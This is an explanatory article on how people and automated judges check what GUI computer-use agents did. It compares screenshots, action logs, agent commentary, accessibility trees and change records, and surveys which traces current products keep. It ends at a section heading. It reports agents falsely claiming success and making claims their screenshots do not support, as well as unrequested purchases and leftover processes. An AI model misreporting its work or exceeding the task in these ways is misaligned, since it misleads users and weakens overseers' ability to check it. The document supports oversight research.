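# Screenshots and text logs for checking what a GUI agent did

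## What does a GUI agent leave behind for a person to check?

A GUI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks through a graphical user interface, clicking, typing and scrolling in the same windows and web pages a person would use. Developers also call these systems computer-use agents, or web agents when they work only in a browser. People use them for tasks such as comparing prices, filling in forms or buying tickets. The agents make mistakes, so someone has to check whether the task went as intended, often without having watched the agent work. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) gave twelve employees of a technology firm an agent to try. Eight wanted to leave it running, do something else and come back later to review.

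A GUI agent leaves behind a trace, which is everything the system recorded about the run and makes available to a reviewer. A trace can include screenshots, lists of clicks and prose. Some of it comes from software that logs events as they happen, and some comes from the model whose work is being checked.

Most research on how people use traces dates from 2025 and 2026, and the experiments are small. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, for example, ran three studies with twelve participants each.

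### The agent loop

A GUI agent has two parts: a model that takes in text and usually images and produces text, and an ordinary program, called the scaffold, that operates the computer on the model's behalf. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the developer documentation for its model Claude, describes how the two interact. The scaffold sends the model the user's task. The model requests a screenshot, then requests an action based on it, such as a left click at a given pair of coordinates. The scaffold performs the click on a real or virtual desktop, captures the result and sends it back, and the model requests the next action. Anthropic calls this cycle the "agent loop", and it normally ends when the model replies with text and requests nothing more. OpenAI documents much the same loop for its own models.

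How closely the trace follows the screen depends on how the developer sets up the loop. Claude can request several actions at once, such as a click, some typing and then a screenshot, and the program runs them in order. Only the screenshot has to return an image. The click and the typing can return just "OK", so the log may have no image of the screen between them. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI recommends having the model write short scripts to operate the interface. A script can contain loops and conditions, so one log entry may represent many clicks.

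An agent may also fail to check the screen again after it acts. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes assumes an action succeeded without checking, and suggests instructing it to take a screenshot after each step and state whether the step worked.

### A run as a sequence of steps

A compact notation comes from Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026), in *HANSEL*, which presents a tool for checking web agents' answers after the fact. They write a run T as an ordered list of n steps, each with four parts:

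T = ⟨s₁, …, sₙ⟩, where sᵢ = (oᵢ, rᵢ, aᵢ, uᵢ)

- The observation oᵢ is what the program gave the model at step i: typically some representation of the current page, sometimes with the result of the previous action, such as an error message.
- The reasoning rᵢ is the model's text about the situation: how the last action went, what the page shows, what to do next.
- The action aᵢ is one operation with its parameters. A click names its target, as in click(index=24), and a search carries its query.
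- The address uᵢ is the URL of the page on which the action took place. It tells a reviewer nothing about the model's thinking, but it lets software group consecutive steps on one page. A desktop program has no such address.

In the 96 web runs that Zhang and colleagues analysed, agents took about 12 steps and visited about 5 pages per task.

The result of action aᵢ appears in the next observation, oᵢ₊₁. In *AgentRewardBench*, a collection of 1,302 web-agent runs with expert judgements, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) write this as oᵢ₊₁ = B(oᵢ, aᵢ), where B is the browser engine. They end each run with a final observation, which shows the result of the last action. That action may well be a click on "Pay". In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) use a simpler version with only screenshots and actions, in which a run of T actions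 has T + 1 screenshots.

A reviewer who checks screenshots may see a page in a form that the agent never had, because some agents observe pages only as text. Llama 3.3, one of the four models that Lù and colleagues tested, takes only text and worked from a textual representation of each page, while the experts who judged its runs looked at screenshots.

### The records and who produces them

Reviewers usually see records of an agent's steps rather than the raw steps, so it helps to ask first who or what wrote each record. For coding agents, *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) distinguishes the stated plan and closing report, which the agent writes, from the log, which the scaffold records as each call happens. The same distinction applies to a GUI agent's trace.

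The software can provide a live view (the agent's screen while it works), screenshots and an action log, which lists clicks, keystrokes and other actions. None of these exists by default. Anthropic advises developers to keep a log of all actions, and a screenshot exists only if the model requested one or the program took one anyway. Cua's *Agent Traces*, the documentation of a tool for running and testing agents, describes a fairly full recording, in which each event has a type, a timestamp, the kind of action and its arguments, and usually a screenshot.

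The agent writes the agent commentary, which is running text about what it is doing and why, and the agent summary, which is the final message saying what it did and what resulted. OpenAI's sample code separates the two with a label on each message, and the program stops only when a non-commentary message arrives and no action is pending. Agent commentary is only part of rᵢ. Anthropic's current models leave out their thinking text by default, but a developer can switch on a summarised version.

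Many interfaces combine the action log and the agent's commentary into a single text log, shown in one panel. The text log reads as one account although it comes from two sources, so a line such as "Selected the 7:45 train" could be either a machine record or the agent's description of what it meant to do.

Applications and web pages expose an accessibility tree for assistive technology such as screen readers, which turn interface content into speech or braille. The tree lists controls by role, name and state. Agents can use it too. For example, with the tool in gptme's *How to Automate GUIs with Computer Use*, an agent can press a button by asking for "push button:Save", without coordinates.

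An annotated screenshot combines an image captured by software with marks, added afterwards by a person or a program, that show where the agent acted or which content supports its answer. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues drew the highlights by hand in their experiments. HANSEL similarly marks rebuilt, working copies of the pages. A language model picks out the relevant passages and the program colours them red. A mark is a judgement about what matters, so it can be wrong even when the image is accurate.

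### One step of an invented run

In an invented example, a user asks an agent on Monday 7 December to buy a single train ticket from Leeds to York for Friday, arriving before nine in the morning. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues use a similar task to explain what a requirement is, noting that the search filter must be set to Friday for a Friday ticket. At step 5, the agent tries to choose the date in the open calendar but clicks one square too far to the right.

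| Record | Who or what produces it | Step 5 in that record |
|---|---|---|
| Live view | Software around the agent | The pointer clicks in the calendar and the date field changes to "Sat 12 Dec", visible to anyone watching at that moment |
| Screenshot | Software around the agent | A still image of the search page after the click, with "Sat 12 Dec" in the date field |
| Annotated screenshot | Software captures the image; a person, a program or another model adds the marks | The same image with a red ring around the spot where the click landed |
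| Action log | Software around the agent | 10:14:07, left click, x = 642, y = 418, OK |
| Agent commentary | The agent | "The calendar is open. I'll choose Friday 11 December." |
| Agent summary | The agent, at the end of the run | "I bought your ticket to York for Friday. The train leaves at 7:45." |
| Accessibility tree | The web page and the browser | button "Saturday 12 December", state: selected |

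In the step notation, o₅ is the page with the open calendar, r₅ is the sentence about Friday, a₅ is the click and u₅ is the address of the search page. The wrong date first appears in o₆. Even if every entry in the table accurately copies what the software registered or the agent wrote, a person who reads only the two entries the agent wrote would still believe that the ticket is for Friday.

### Three things a reviewer may want to check

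The obvious thing to check is whether the result is right, such as whether the user has a ticket for the correct day, arriving in time. The result is an answer if the user asked a question, or the state in which the agent leaves the world if the user gave it an errand. For Rosset and colleagues, the test is whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

A reviewer may also care whether the steps were acceptable. If the agent had picked Friday correctly but paid without asking, the user could still object, and OpenAI's guidance tells developers to keep users in control of purchases. An agent can also act properly and still fail. Rosset and colleagues describe one that finds the correct product but meets a login wall before it can add the item to the cart. They give it full marks for process, although the user ends up with nothing. Annotators for *CUARewardBench* (2025), a test set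 for automatic judges of such runs, marked bad actions inside successful runs and good actions inside failed ones.

The agent might also have caused side effects, such as by leaving a pre-ticked insurance box alone or signing the user up for a newsletter. Researchers disagree on how to count these. Lù and colleagues ask their experts about side effects separately from success, so a run can succeed and still be flagged for unwanted purchases. *CUARewardBench* makes harmful side effects part of its definition of success, and Rosset and colleagues say that unrequested side effects nearly always make the outcome a failure. The same ticket with unrequested insurance could therefore pass in one dataset and fail in another. For a person checking their own errand, it seems better to treat side effects as a separate question, because they can't answer it by looking at the ticket, and perhaps not from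 the trace either. *VeriCUA* (2026), which concerns automatic checking, starts from the premise that recorded observations can omit part of the system's state, so a checker has to inspect the live environment.

Careful reviewers do not always agree on a run's outcome or process. In the benchmark by Lù and colleagues, two experts agreed on success in 89.3% of the runs they both judged. Rosset and colleagues had at least two paid annotators review each of 106 runs and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.53 to 0.57 on the outcome and 0.36 to 0.45 on the process. The process is evidently harder to judge than the outcome, or there is at least less agreement on how to judge it.

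### How studies measure checking

In most experiments on checking, researchers show people finished runs, some of them wrong, and ask them to judge each one. The share of errors caught is the fraction of wrong outputs that people reject. Overall accuracy also counts the correct outputs they accept. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, in their controlled study, and Zhang and colleagues both made half the outputs wrong, so a participant who accepts everything scores 50% on accuracy but catches no errors.

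Some studies require participants to act on errors as well as find them. Participants in the HANSEL experiment had to submit the correct answer, so they earned nothing for spotting a mistake unless they also corrected it. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an experiment with programming tasks, similarly defines effective oversight as both identifying a planted defect and addressing it.

Over-reliance means accepting a wrong output, and under-reliance means rejecting a right one. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) treats avoiding both as the goal. When people can answer only yes or no, the over-reliance rate is 100% minus the share of errors they catch. The two rates no longer have to add up to 100% if people have a third option, such as "Insufficient information to confirm", which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues offered in an earlier study. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build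 human-compatible AI* (2025) also points out that acceptance only approximates reliance, since a person may have reached the same conclusion independently.

Researchers usually measure checking time from when a task appears until the participant submits a verdict or answer. This time means little without accuracy, because a quick but wrong verdict saves no work. Zhang and colleagues therefore based their main comparison on the 88 of 112 trials that ended in a correct answer, then repeated it on all 112.

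Participants rated their own confidence on a scale from 1 to 7 in both the HANSEL experiment and the controlled study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues. These ratings should be listed separately from the number of errors caught, because a display that raises confidence without helping people catch more errors has arguably made checking worse.

Some of these studies report differences as an effect size such as Hedges' g, which measures the gap between two conditions in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. According to Scientifically Sound's *Common misinterpretations of statistical tests* (2016), the 95% confidence interval around an effect size comes from a procedure whose intervals contain the true effect 95% of the time if the statistical model holds. A wide interval means the estimate is imprecise, and one that includes zero means the true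 difference could be zero or in the opposite direction.

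## What does each kind of record show, and what does it miss?

A reviewer can find an error in a trace only if some record in it contains a sign of the error. In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system that shows a text log beside a live view of the agent's browser and saves screenshots along the way. One task was to put a Hawaiian pizza from a particular restaurant into an online cart, and one participant decided to add garlic puffs and fries. The log listed three items as added, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser correctly showed only two.

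This was the only failure in nine completed attempts at the pizza task, and checking the cart would have revealed it. Even an accurate action log could mislead someone in the same way, because it could show three clicks on "Add to cart" when the shop's website registered only two.

### Screenshots

A screenshot shows the state of a page, such as the contents of a cart, the date in a search field or a filter the agent left unset. This can expose a mistake in a run that otherwise looks methodical. Rosset and colleagues describe a search for the cheapest certified pre-owned Porsche 911 that met several conditions. The agent set the right filters and sorted by price, so an annotator was inclined to pass the run, but a cheaper car was visible in the results. In another task, the agent was asked only to compare shipping options for a coolant sensor, but a screenshot shows that it added the sensor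 to the cart.

Screenshots can also show that an answer is unsupported. *EVIDENT* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026) ran six agents on 220 web tasks and checked whether the information needed to support each answer ever appeared on screen. The best agent, which used Google's Gemini, gave an answer that looked successful in 83.2% of runs, but the screenshots supported the answer in only 48.6%. In 12.7% of runs the necessary evidence never appeared on screen, and in 21.8% it did, but the answer went beyond it. In one case of missing evidence, an agent said that the medical site WebMD recognises burnout as a real medical condition, but it had only reached a page of search results with loosely related titles such as "Diabetes Burnout".

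An automated judge assigned these labels. Three people then reviewed the 27 Gemini runs it had marked as lacking the evidence, and all three agreed on 25. This kind of error takes more work to confirm than a wrong date, which a single image can show, because a reviewer has to check every image to establish that a claim appears in none of them.

Screenshots can miss content that was on the page. Magentic-UI takes them at regular intervals, so an error message that comes and goes between two captures won't be in any of them. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues prepared runs for a later experiment, they had to retake screenshots by hand where the system had captured a page before it loaded, or where the agent had cited text further down a page without scrolling to it. The agent had read the text it cited, but a reviewer with only the screenshots would have had reason to think the agent had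 invented it.

Continuous video would show what happens between screenshots. *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) trains an automated judge on such recordings. Its software discards the parts of the picture that barely change between frames, which suggests that a person checking the full video would have to watch a lot of repetition.

Some of an agent's changes never appear on screen. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared two automatic checks with human verdicts on 120 completed runs. A language model working from screenshots agreed with the human verdict on 95 runs, and a program that inspected the application's state directly agreed on 113. The difference makes sense for work in a terminal, a window for typed commands, because a screenshot shows only the last part of a long output.

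A screenshot also shows little about how a control works. Liu, Zhong and Shi (2026) point out in *TACTILE* that a screenshot can show the word "Send" without showing whether it belongs to an enabled button. A screenshot of the wrong date also doesn't show why the agent chose it.

### Action logs

An action log gives the order of the steps and the exact input. A screenshot of search results may cut off a long query, but the log keeps every character. Logs also help detect when an agent repeats steps without making progress. Lù and colleagues had experts mark such runs, and an automated judge that read only the text of the steps found 59.1% of them. When the judge also received the final screenshot, it found only 18.5%, but 92% of the runs it flagged were correct, compared with 78% without the screenshot.

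A log's entries refer to things that are not in the log. The entry click(index=24) means that the agent clicked the element numbered 24 in the program's list for that page. Without the list or the page, a reader cannot tell whether that element was "Pay" or "Cancel", and the same number may refer to something else on the next page. Similarly, to interpret a click at x = 642, y = 418, a reviewer needs the screenshot from just before the click to see what was under the pointer, and the next one to see what happened.

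Liu and colleagues built Tactile partly to make such entries intelligible. It is a layer of software between an agent and the desktop, and it handles each step in four stages:

1. It observes the screen and lists possible targets. It takes these from the accessibility tree where it can, then from text recognised in the image, and otherwise from regions of the picture.
2. The agent chooses a target, such as "the enabled Send button", instead of a pair of coordinates.
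3. Tactile presses the button through the accessibility interface if the application allows it, and clicks the spot on the screen if not.
4. It observes the screen again and looks for a sign that the action worked, such as a dialog that has closed. If the sign is weak, the log records that too.

The resulting log names the object, the evidence that identified it, the operation and the outcome. A developer can tell whether the right button was missing from the list, ranked too low for the agent to notice, or pressed without any confirmation. Liu and colleagues found that on a set of Mac tasks, OpenAI's coding agent Codex succeeded 50.0% of the time with Tactile and 41.1% without it. They did not test whether people find more errors with these logs, though an entry that names the Send button is easier to check than one that gives its position.

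### Agent commentary

The agent's commentary is the only one of the usual records that gives a reason for an action. In the invented train booking, it shows that the agent meant to pick Friday, so the agent booked a Saturday ticket because it misclicked, not because it misread the request. But the same model reads the page and writes the commentary, so if it misreads the page, the commentary may repeat the mistake.

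Lù and colleagues found cases where an agent's commentary was confidently wrong. In one run, the user asked for the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened the second product in the first row but wrote that it had found the item in the second row. In another, an agent tried several times to apply a search filter, failed, and stated that it had succeeded. An automated judge accepted both accounts. A reviewer who reads only the commentary has no better way to catch such errors.

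Commentary is more useful when compared with another record. Rosset and colleagues list, as one type of error, a mismatch between the action an agent says it will take and the one it requests in the same message. Detecting this requires both the commentary and the action log. Their automated verifier also scores each run twice, first from the text of the actions and then with the screenshots, and treats a discrepancy as a possible false claim. Where the text and screenshots conflict, it relies on the screenshots. In one run, the agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved on earlier results by 6.2% on a standard measure, but the abstract on its screen gave 2.8%.

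### Accessibility trees

The accessibility tree can show details about controls that are unclear in an image, such as whether a pale grey button is disabled or which calendar date is selected. The experts who labelled runs for Lù and colleagues could consult the trees and the environment itself when the screenshots were insufficient.

A tree can also contain more than the screen showed. *Do LLMs Need to See Everything?* (2026), a study of phone agents, notes that interface trees include hidden and off-screen elements. This is useful for checking the bottom of a long page, but a price in the tree may have been inside a closed menu and not visible on the screen.

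The accessibility tree usually omits anything that an application only draws on the screen. Liu and colleagues list canvases, remote desktops, media timelines and image-only controls. In the video editor CapCut, for example, the tree covers menus, dialogs and some buttons, but the timeline, preview and trim handles require vision. A reviewer could confirm from the tree that the agent exported a video, but not see that it had cut the clip in the wrong place. Even ordinary controls may lack a name or have an out-of-date state.

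Trees can be very long. While an agent scheduled a meeting in Zoom, Tactile recorded 468 elements with the date picker open. *MCP-Driven Accessibility Tree Standardization for AI-Powered Screen Reader Agents* (2026), which reviews earlier work, describes an agent system that cuts the tree to a fixed length before passing it to the model. If a trace keeps only the shortened tree, the element a reviewer wants may be missing. The paper also cites the complaint that trees vary in completeness between platforms and applications.

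### Tests with automated judges

Most direct comparisons of these formats use a language model as the reviewer. Lù and colleagues gave judges the text of an agent's steps and added the final page as a screenshot, an accessibility tree, both or neither. They compared the verdicts with those of their experts. Precision is the share of runs passed by the judge that the experts also considered successful, so low precision means that the judge accepted many failures. Recall is the share of successful runs that the judge passed. The results for a judge based on GPT-4o mini were:

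| Final page given to the judge | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | 64.5% | 78.3% |
| Accessibility tree | 61.5% | 86.1% |
| Both | 62.1% | 81.7% |
| Neither | 60.7% | 73.9% |

The judge recognised more of the successes with the tree, as did the three other models that Lù and colleagues tried with each format. The differences in precision were small, and neither format was consistently better. No judge's precision exceeded 70%, so at least three in ten of the runs they passed had failed. The models are now old, and the comparison between formats is more informative than the scores. Either format added surprisingly little. A judge that never saw the final page had a precision only four points below the best in the table, presumably because it was relying on the agent's account anyway.

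The judge wasn't good at noticing side effects with either format. It flagged 31.9% of the affected runs when given the screenshot and 70.8% when given the tree, but about 93% of its flags were false in both cases. It flagged 76.4% when given neither, so the tree probably didn't cause the higher rate.

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran a newer test on phones in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, using 931 runs that graduate students labeled as successes or failures. Adding the text trees that describe each screen to three screenshots per run barely changed the judge's accuracy, which went from 84.0% to 84.3% with one model and from 87.3% to 86.9% with another. Adding more screenshots helped more. With GPT-5 mini, accuracy rose from 83.8% with only the last screenshot to 90.8% with 48 spread across the run.

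A judge that worked mainly from text (the actions and the trees) still did well. It was right in 79.0% to 88.2% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 84.9% to 90.9% for the judge with 48 screenshots. The two judges also had different instructions, so the format of the record may not account for the whole gap.

Nam and colleagues' judge agreed with people on 89% to 97% of runs, depending on length, when it first wrote notes on what the screenshots showed and then reached a verdict from those notes. When it judged from the images directly, agreement was 58% to 72%. Because the notes came from the screenshots, this is evidence for taking notes, not for replacing images with logs. The notes also lost information. In one run, a product photo supported the agent's answer, but the judge's notes left out the visual details, and it could not verify the claim.

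Neither images nor text was consistently better in these tests. Seeing more moments of the run seems to matter at least as much as the format, and the phone study is the clearest evidence of this.

A machine judge can only partly stand in for a person, because it can process 48 reduced screenshots or a tree with hundreds of elements, which few people would read through. Its mistakes also depend on the model. Wang and colleagues looked at runs that at least four of five judging methods got wrong. With GPT-5 mini, 30 of the 48 runs were successes that the judges had rejected. With a Qwen model, 71 of 78 were failures that the judges had accepted. There is no obvious reason to expect people's mistakes to resemble one model's more than the other's.

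The human verdicts in these tests are imperfect too. Rosset and colleagues had annotators judge runs, then showed them the verifier's reasoning. The annotators changed 34 verdicts on the outcome, 31 of them from success to failure. One annotator had accepted a list of services at UPS parcel points because they sounded like normal UPS services, although no screenshot showed them. Rosset and colleagues also had an expert review 30 runs that Lù and colleagues' annotators had passed, and the expert rejected 8. Agreement with human verdicts therefore cannot measure the errors that people miss.

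Human reviewers, like automated judges, are limited by what the record contains. In seven of the phone judges' errors, the agent had changed something that the screenshots did not show, so a person looking at the same images could not have seen the change either.

### Files, permissions and lasting changes

An agent with access to a whole computer can install packages, edit configuration files or leave a program running after the task ends. *What Did It Actually Do?* (Peng and Li, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people about such agents, particularly OpenClaw, which can run commands and install add-ons called skills. Participants were often unsure whether they could tell what an agent had changed, or whether uninstalling it would remove everything. They wanted a way to reconstruct events afterwards, not just more warnings beforehand.

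Peng and Li designed AgentTrace in response. It has five views:

- A timeline groups low-level operations into readable steps, such as "install dependencies".
- A map of resources lists the files, folders, network connections and browser data that the agent touched.
- A permission history gives the tool and account behind each action, and whether the user approved it.
- A provenance view links an action to what prompted it, which may be the user's request, a skill's instructions or text on a web page.
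- A summary of persistent changes lists what remains, such as altered settings, installed packages and scheduled tasks.

The last view shows what is still running, which is hard to tell from a chronological log. A log may record that the agent started a service at step 12, but the reader then has to work out whether it has since stopped.

Twelve people tested AgentTrace on three prepared scenarios. In one, the agent had completed a task on the user's computer but left a network port open and a background process running. Participants compared AgentTrace with a chat-style summary and a simplified text log. They answered 84.7% of factual questions correctly with AgentTrace and 61.3% with the summary and log. With AgentTrace, they also identified more of the risky actions (3.8 versus 2.1 on a five-point scale) and made better plans for cleaning up.

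These differences are large, but AgentTrace is an interface mock-up, and participants reviewed scenarios written for the study rather than their own runs. Each person saw the scenarios in both formats, so some knowledge may have carried over, although Peng and Li varied the order. The questions were also about things AgentTrace lists explicitly, such as changed settings and open ports. The test therefore shows that people can use this information when an interface lists it. It does not show whether a working system could capture all of it, or how AgentTrace would compare with screenshots, which neither format included.

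Side effects seem rare in web tasks. Across three benchmarks and two agents, the verifier by Rosset and colleagues found 0.002 to 0.02 side effects per run, compared with 0.4 to 1.1 false or unsupported claims. But it works from actions and screenshots, so it would miss most changes that don't appear on screen. An agent in a browser also has fewer chances to cause side effects than one with access to files and commands.

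### Which errors each record can reveal

The table below adapts several error types from Rosset and colleagues and adds others from the cases above. Its entries are inferences from what each record contains, since no experiment has measured detection for every combination of error and record. "Change record" means a list, like the one in AgentTrace, of touched files, permissions and lasting changes.

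| Error | Screenshots | Action log | Agent commentary | Accessibility tree | Change record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong date, item or filter | Yes, if on screen at capture | Typed values yes; clicks only beside the page | Shows the intention | Yes, if the control has a name and state | No |
| Action that did not take effect, such as a missing cart item | Yes, on a later page | Shows only the attempt | May claim success | Yes, if the later page lists the items | No |
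| Claim with no basis in the pages visited | Yes, after a check of every image; off-screen text may be missing | No | May repeat the claim | Yes, if the trace keeps every full tree | No |
| Repeated steps without progress | Partly, as near-identical images | Yes | Sometimes | Partly, as unchanged states | No |
| Action that differs from the stated intention | Shows the result | Yes, beside the commentary | Yes, beside the action log | Helps to identify the control | No |
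| Unstated assumption or substitution | Sometimes | Rarely | Only if the agent mentions it | Sometimes | No |
| Unrequested item in a cart | Yes, if the cart is on screen | Shows the click | Sometimes | Yes, if the page lists the items | No |
| Purchase without permission | Shows the confirmation page | Shows the click | Sometimes | Shows the confirmation text | Yes, if it records approvals |
| Changed file or program left running | Rarely | Partly, through the command | Sometimes | Rarely | Yes |
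| Wrong picture, colour or video cut | Yes | No | May misdescribe it | Usually not | No |

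## Which records do current products show and keep?

Few current products give users all of these records. Among the help articles that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft had online between June and November 2026, only Microsoft's describe a replay of a finished run. The other three companies' products let users follow the agent while it works, but afterwards users mainly have the conversation, which normally ends with the agent's own summary.

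### What users see during and after a run

OpenAI's current web agent works in a browser on a remote computer. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* (November 2026), users follow its progress in the conversation and confirm bookings or payments there. OpenAI advises users to check screenshots, so they evidently see some, but it doesn't say whether there is one for each step. Users can also ask for a link that lets them take control of the browser. The ChatGPT desktop app has a separate built-in browser, in which the user and the agent see the same page, according to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* (July 2026).

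OpenAI keeps ordinary chats until the user deletes them, then removes them from its systems within 30 days. It doesn't say whether cloud-browser screenshots follow this rule. But in OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, an earlier product that has since been withdrawn, screenshots stayed in the conversation history until the user deleted the chat, and OpenAI then had up to 90 days to erase them.

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for longer tasks, opens a browser in a side panel next to the task transcript, so the user can watch it live without an extra click (Anthropic, *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork*, November 2026). Claude in Chrome, a browser extension, works in the user's own tabs. Anthropic warns in *Use Claude in Chrome safely* (November 2026) that the extension's screenshots become part of the conversation and that users can reopen saved sessions on other devices. It doesn't say whether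 users can page through the screenshots in a reopened session.

Claude can also operate desktop programs. On recent Macs it does so in background windows by default, according to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* (November 2026). People can keep using the computer while Claude works, but they may see less of what it does than with the "Full control" setting.

Google's agent, auto browse, works in a Chrome tab. 9to5Google's *Chrome rolling out Gemini 3-powered ‘auto browse’ with Google AI Pro* (2026) reported that, at its launch in January, the agent showed its steps in a side panel and put a glow around the tab. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* (August 2026) adds that users review a plan before the agent starts. Afterwards, they can reread the chat in their Gemini activity and find the sites the agent visited, marked with an icon,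 in Chrome's history. In the invented train booking, the history would show that the agent visited the rail company's website but probably not which date it picked.

Google mentions neither screenshots nor a replay in those instructions. In August 2026, however, it listed screen captures among the remote-browser data it collects. Google deletes Gemini activity after 18 months by default, according to *Gemini*, its undated guide to privacy settings.

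Microsoft offers much more detail in Copilot Studio, its tool for building business agents. As of June 2026, it provides a transcript with the agent's reasoning messages and a screenshot for each action. Selecting the computer-use step in a diagram of the run opens a side panel with a replay, a series of screenshots with navigation controls. The panel also lists each action's type, coordinates and time, and has a button for exporting the log. Its "Summary" section contains the instruction, the inputs and figures such as the run's duration and number of actions, rather than a summary by the agent.

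Microsoft wrote these instructions for people who build and manage agents, and doesn't say which records a colleague who only submits a task can open. Even builders needed a Microsoft Exchange licence and an inbox to view past activity, according to a 2025 version of Microsoft's documentation.

Cua's open-source tool automatically saves its traces in a folder on the developer's computer. A typed command opens them in a viewer that shows a timeline, screenshots, action details and, where available, the agent's reasoning. The tool shortens long reasoning text. Cua's undated documentation gives no retention period, so the files presumably stay until someone deletes them.

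| Product and date | Screenshots after the run | Text log | Replay | Default retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT cloud browser, November 2026 | Some; extent not stated | Progress in the conversation | Not mentioned | Chats until deleted; screenshots not stated |
| Claude in Chrome and Cowork, November 2026 | Part of the conversation in Chrome; display not stated | Task transcript | Not mentioned; users can reopen Chrome sessions | Not stated for the user's history |
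| Google auto browse, August 2026 | Not mentioned | Steps in the side panel (January 2026) | Not mentioned | 18 months for Gemini activity |
| Microsoft Copilot Studio, June 2026 | One for each action | Actions with coordinates and times; reasoning messages | Yes, after an extra click | 7 days for detailed logs |
| Cua, undated | With most events | Actions and arguments; reasoning if available | Yes, in a trace viewer | No stated limit |

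### What administrators can retrieve

An organisation's administrator may see different records from the person who gave the agent the task. Anthropic lets administrators on its Enterprise plan retrieve transcripts through the Compliance API, an interface for audits and legal searches. According to Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts* (November 2026), these contain the user's prompts, Claude's replies, its tool calls and the text of the results. They leave out Claude's thinking and all images. An administrator checking the train booking would therefore see the click and Claude's sentence about Friday, but not the screenshot with Saturday's date. They could spot the error only if Claude had also read the page as text.

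Anthropic keeps these transcripts for six years by default when the session ran on the user's own machine, or for 30 days if the organisation has turned on Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law. Transcripts of cloud sessions have no default time limit. Anthropic assembles the transcripts of local sessions from the requests that reach its servers, so they omit any activity on the computer that isn't sent there. The software on the user's machine can also send earlier assistant messages as conversation history. If Anthropic can't match one of these messages to a reply it captured, it marks the message's authorship as unverified.

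This access is fairly new. Syracuse University's *Claude Cowork* explains that the university kept Cowork off for everyone, mainly because its activity appeared in neither Anthropic's audit logs nor the Compliance API. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* has since announced access to the transcripts through that API. Administrators can also stream Cowork events to their own monitoring systems, but Anthropic exports nothing until they set this up.

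OpenAI's equivalent for Enterprise and Edu customers, the Compliance API, includes conversation messages and several kinds of log. Its *Compliance API documentation* (November 2026) gives a retention period of 30 days, so an organisation that wants to keep logs for longer has to download them continuously. The documentation doesn't mention browser screenshots. Administrators could retrieve the conversation from the withdrawn ChatGPT agent, but not the individual actions. OpenAI's *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace* (November 2026) explains how administrators can restrict the sites and programs an agent uses, but not how to retrieve a record of what it did there.

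On Google work and school accounts, the administrator controls the activity settings. Google warns in an undated help article that users may not be able to see how long it keeps their chats. Google's instructions for auto browse don't mention what the administrator can retrieve.

In Microsoft's Copilot Studio, administrators can keep detailed logs for longer than seven days, or forever. They can also choose "Data without screenshots", but this applies only to the detailed logs, so an organisation that picks it for privacy still stores screenshots in the ordinary transcripts. Administrators can also send run logs to Purview, Microsoft's compliance service. It keeps audit data for up to 180 days, or 365 with an E5 licence, according to Topedia's *Auditing Copilot agent changes with Microsoft Purview* (2026).

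### Privacy and redaction

A screenshot copies whatever is visible, including content unrelated to the task. If an agent opens a mailbox to find a booking number, the screenshot may also show the senders and subject lines of twenty other messages. Anthropic warns that Claude's screenshots can include other people's personal data. Claude in Chrome starts taking screenshots when the user opens the side panel.

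Text logs are easier to search than screenshots, and a program can usually find and remove an email address more reliably in a log than in an image, but someone still has to run that program. Anthropic does not mask credentials or personal data in its compliance transcripts, and it tells organisations to treat the transcripts as sensitive. An action log that records keystrokes could also contain a password that the screen showed only as dots.

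OpenAI moved from images to text in a related product. Chronicle, a feature from April 2026, took screenshots of the user's desktop so that OpenAI's coding agent Codex would know what the user had been working on. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Codex for Mac now watches your screen to build context* pointed out a privacy problem, since OpenAI sent those images to its servers. Vaughan (2026) reports that by September OpenAI had replaced Chronicle with Computer History, which takes no screenshots and records clicks, keystrokes and switches between programs in text files. Both features record the user's work rather than an agent's, but a GUI agent's developers face the same choice between screenshots and text when they design its trace.

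The makers mostly try to protect passwords by keeping them away from the model and out of the screenshots. When a user took over ChatGPT agent's browser to sign in, OpenAI stopped capturing screenshots. Its newer cloud browser has a sign-in form that sends the username and password straight to the remote browser, where the model can't see them. Microsoft announced in February 2026 that Copilot Studio encrypts stored credentials and never exposes them to the model.

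None of this hides a bank balance or private message that appears after the user signs in. Pausing the screenshots also leaves a gap in the trace. If the user accidentally changes the travel date while signing in, a later reviewer will see the new date but not who changed it.

For everything else on the screen, these products mostly rely on omitting or deleting whole images. Anthropic's undated *What Personal Data May Be Processed by Computer Use?* gives a default of 30 days for deleting screenshots from Anthropic's systems. It is unclear whether the images are still there when someone reopens an older Chrome session. An automated safety check can also access the latest screenshot, and Anthropic may keep a copy in its record of that check.

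Deleting a session may not delete all of its text. In tests for Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Cowork*, deletion removed the screenshots but left 3.5 MB of logs from subordinate agents on the disk, readable by any account on the computer. Administrators also can't centrally delete the locally stored history of sessions on users' own computers, according to Anthropic (November 2026).

### A storage estimate

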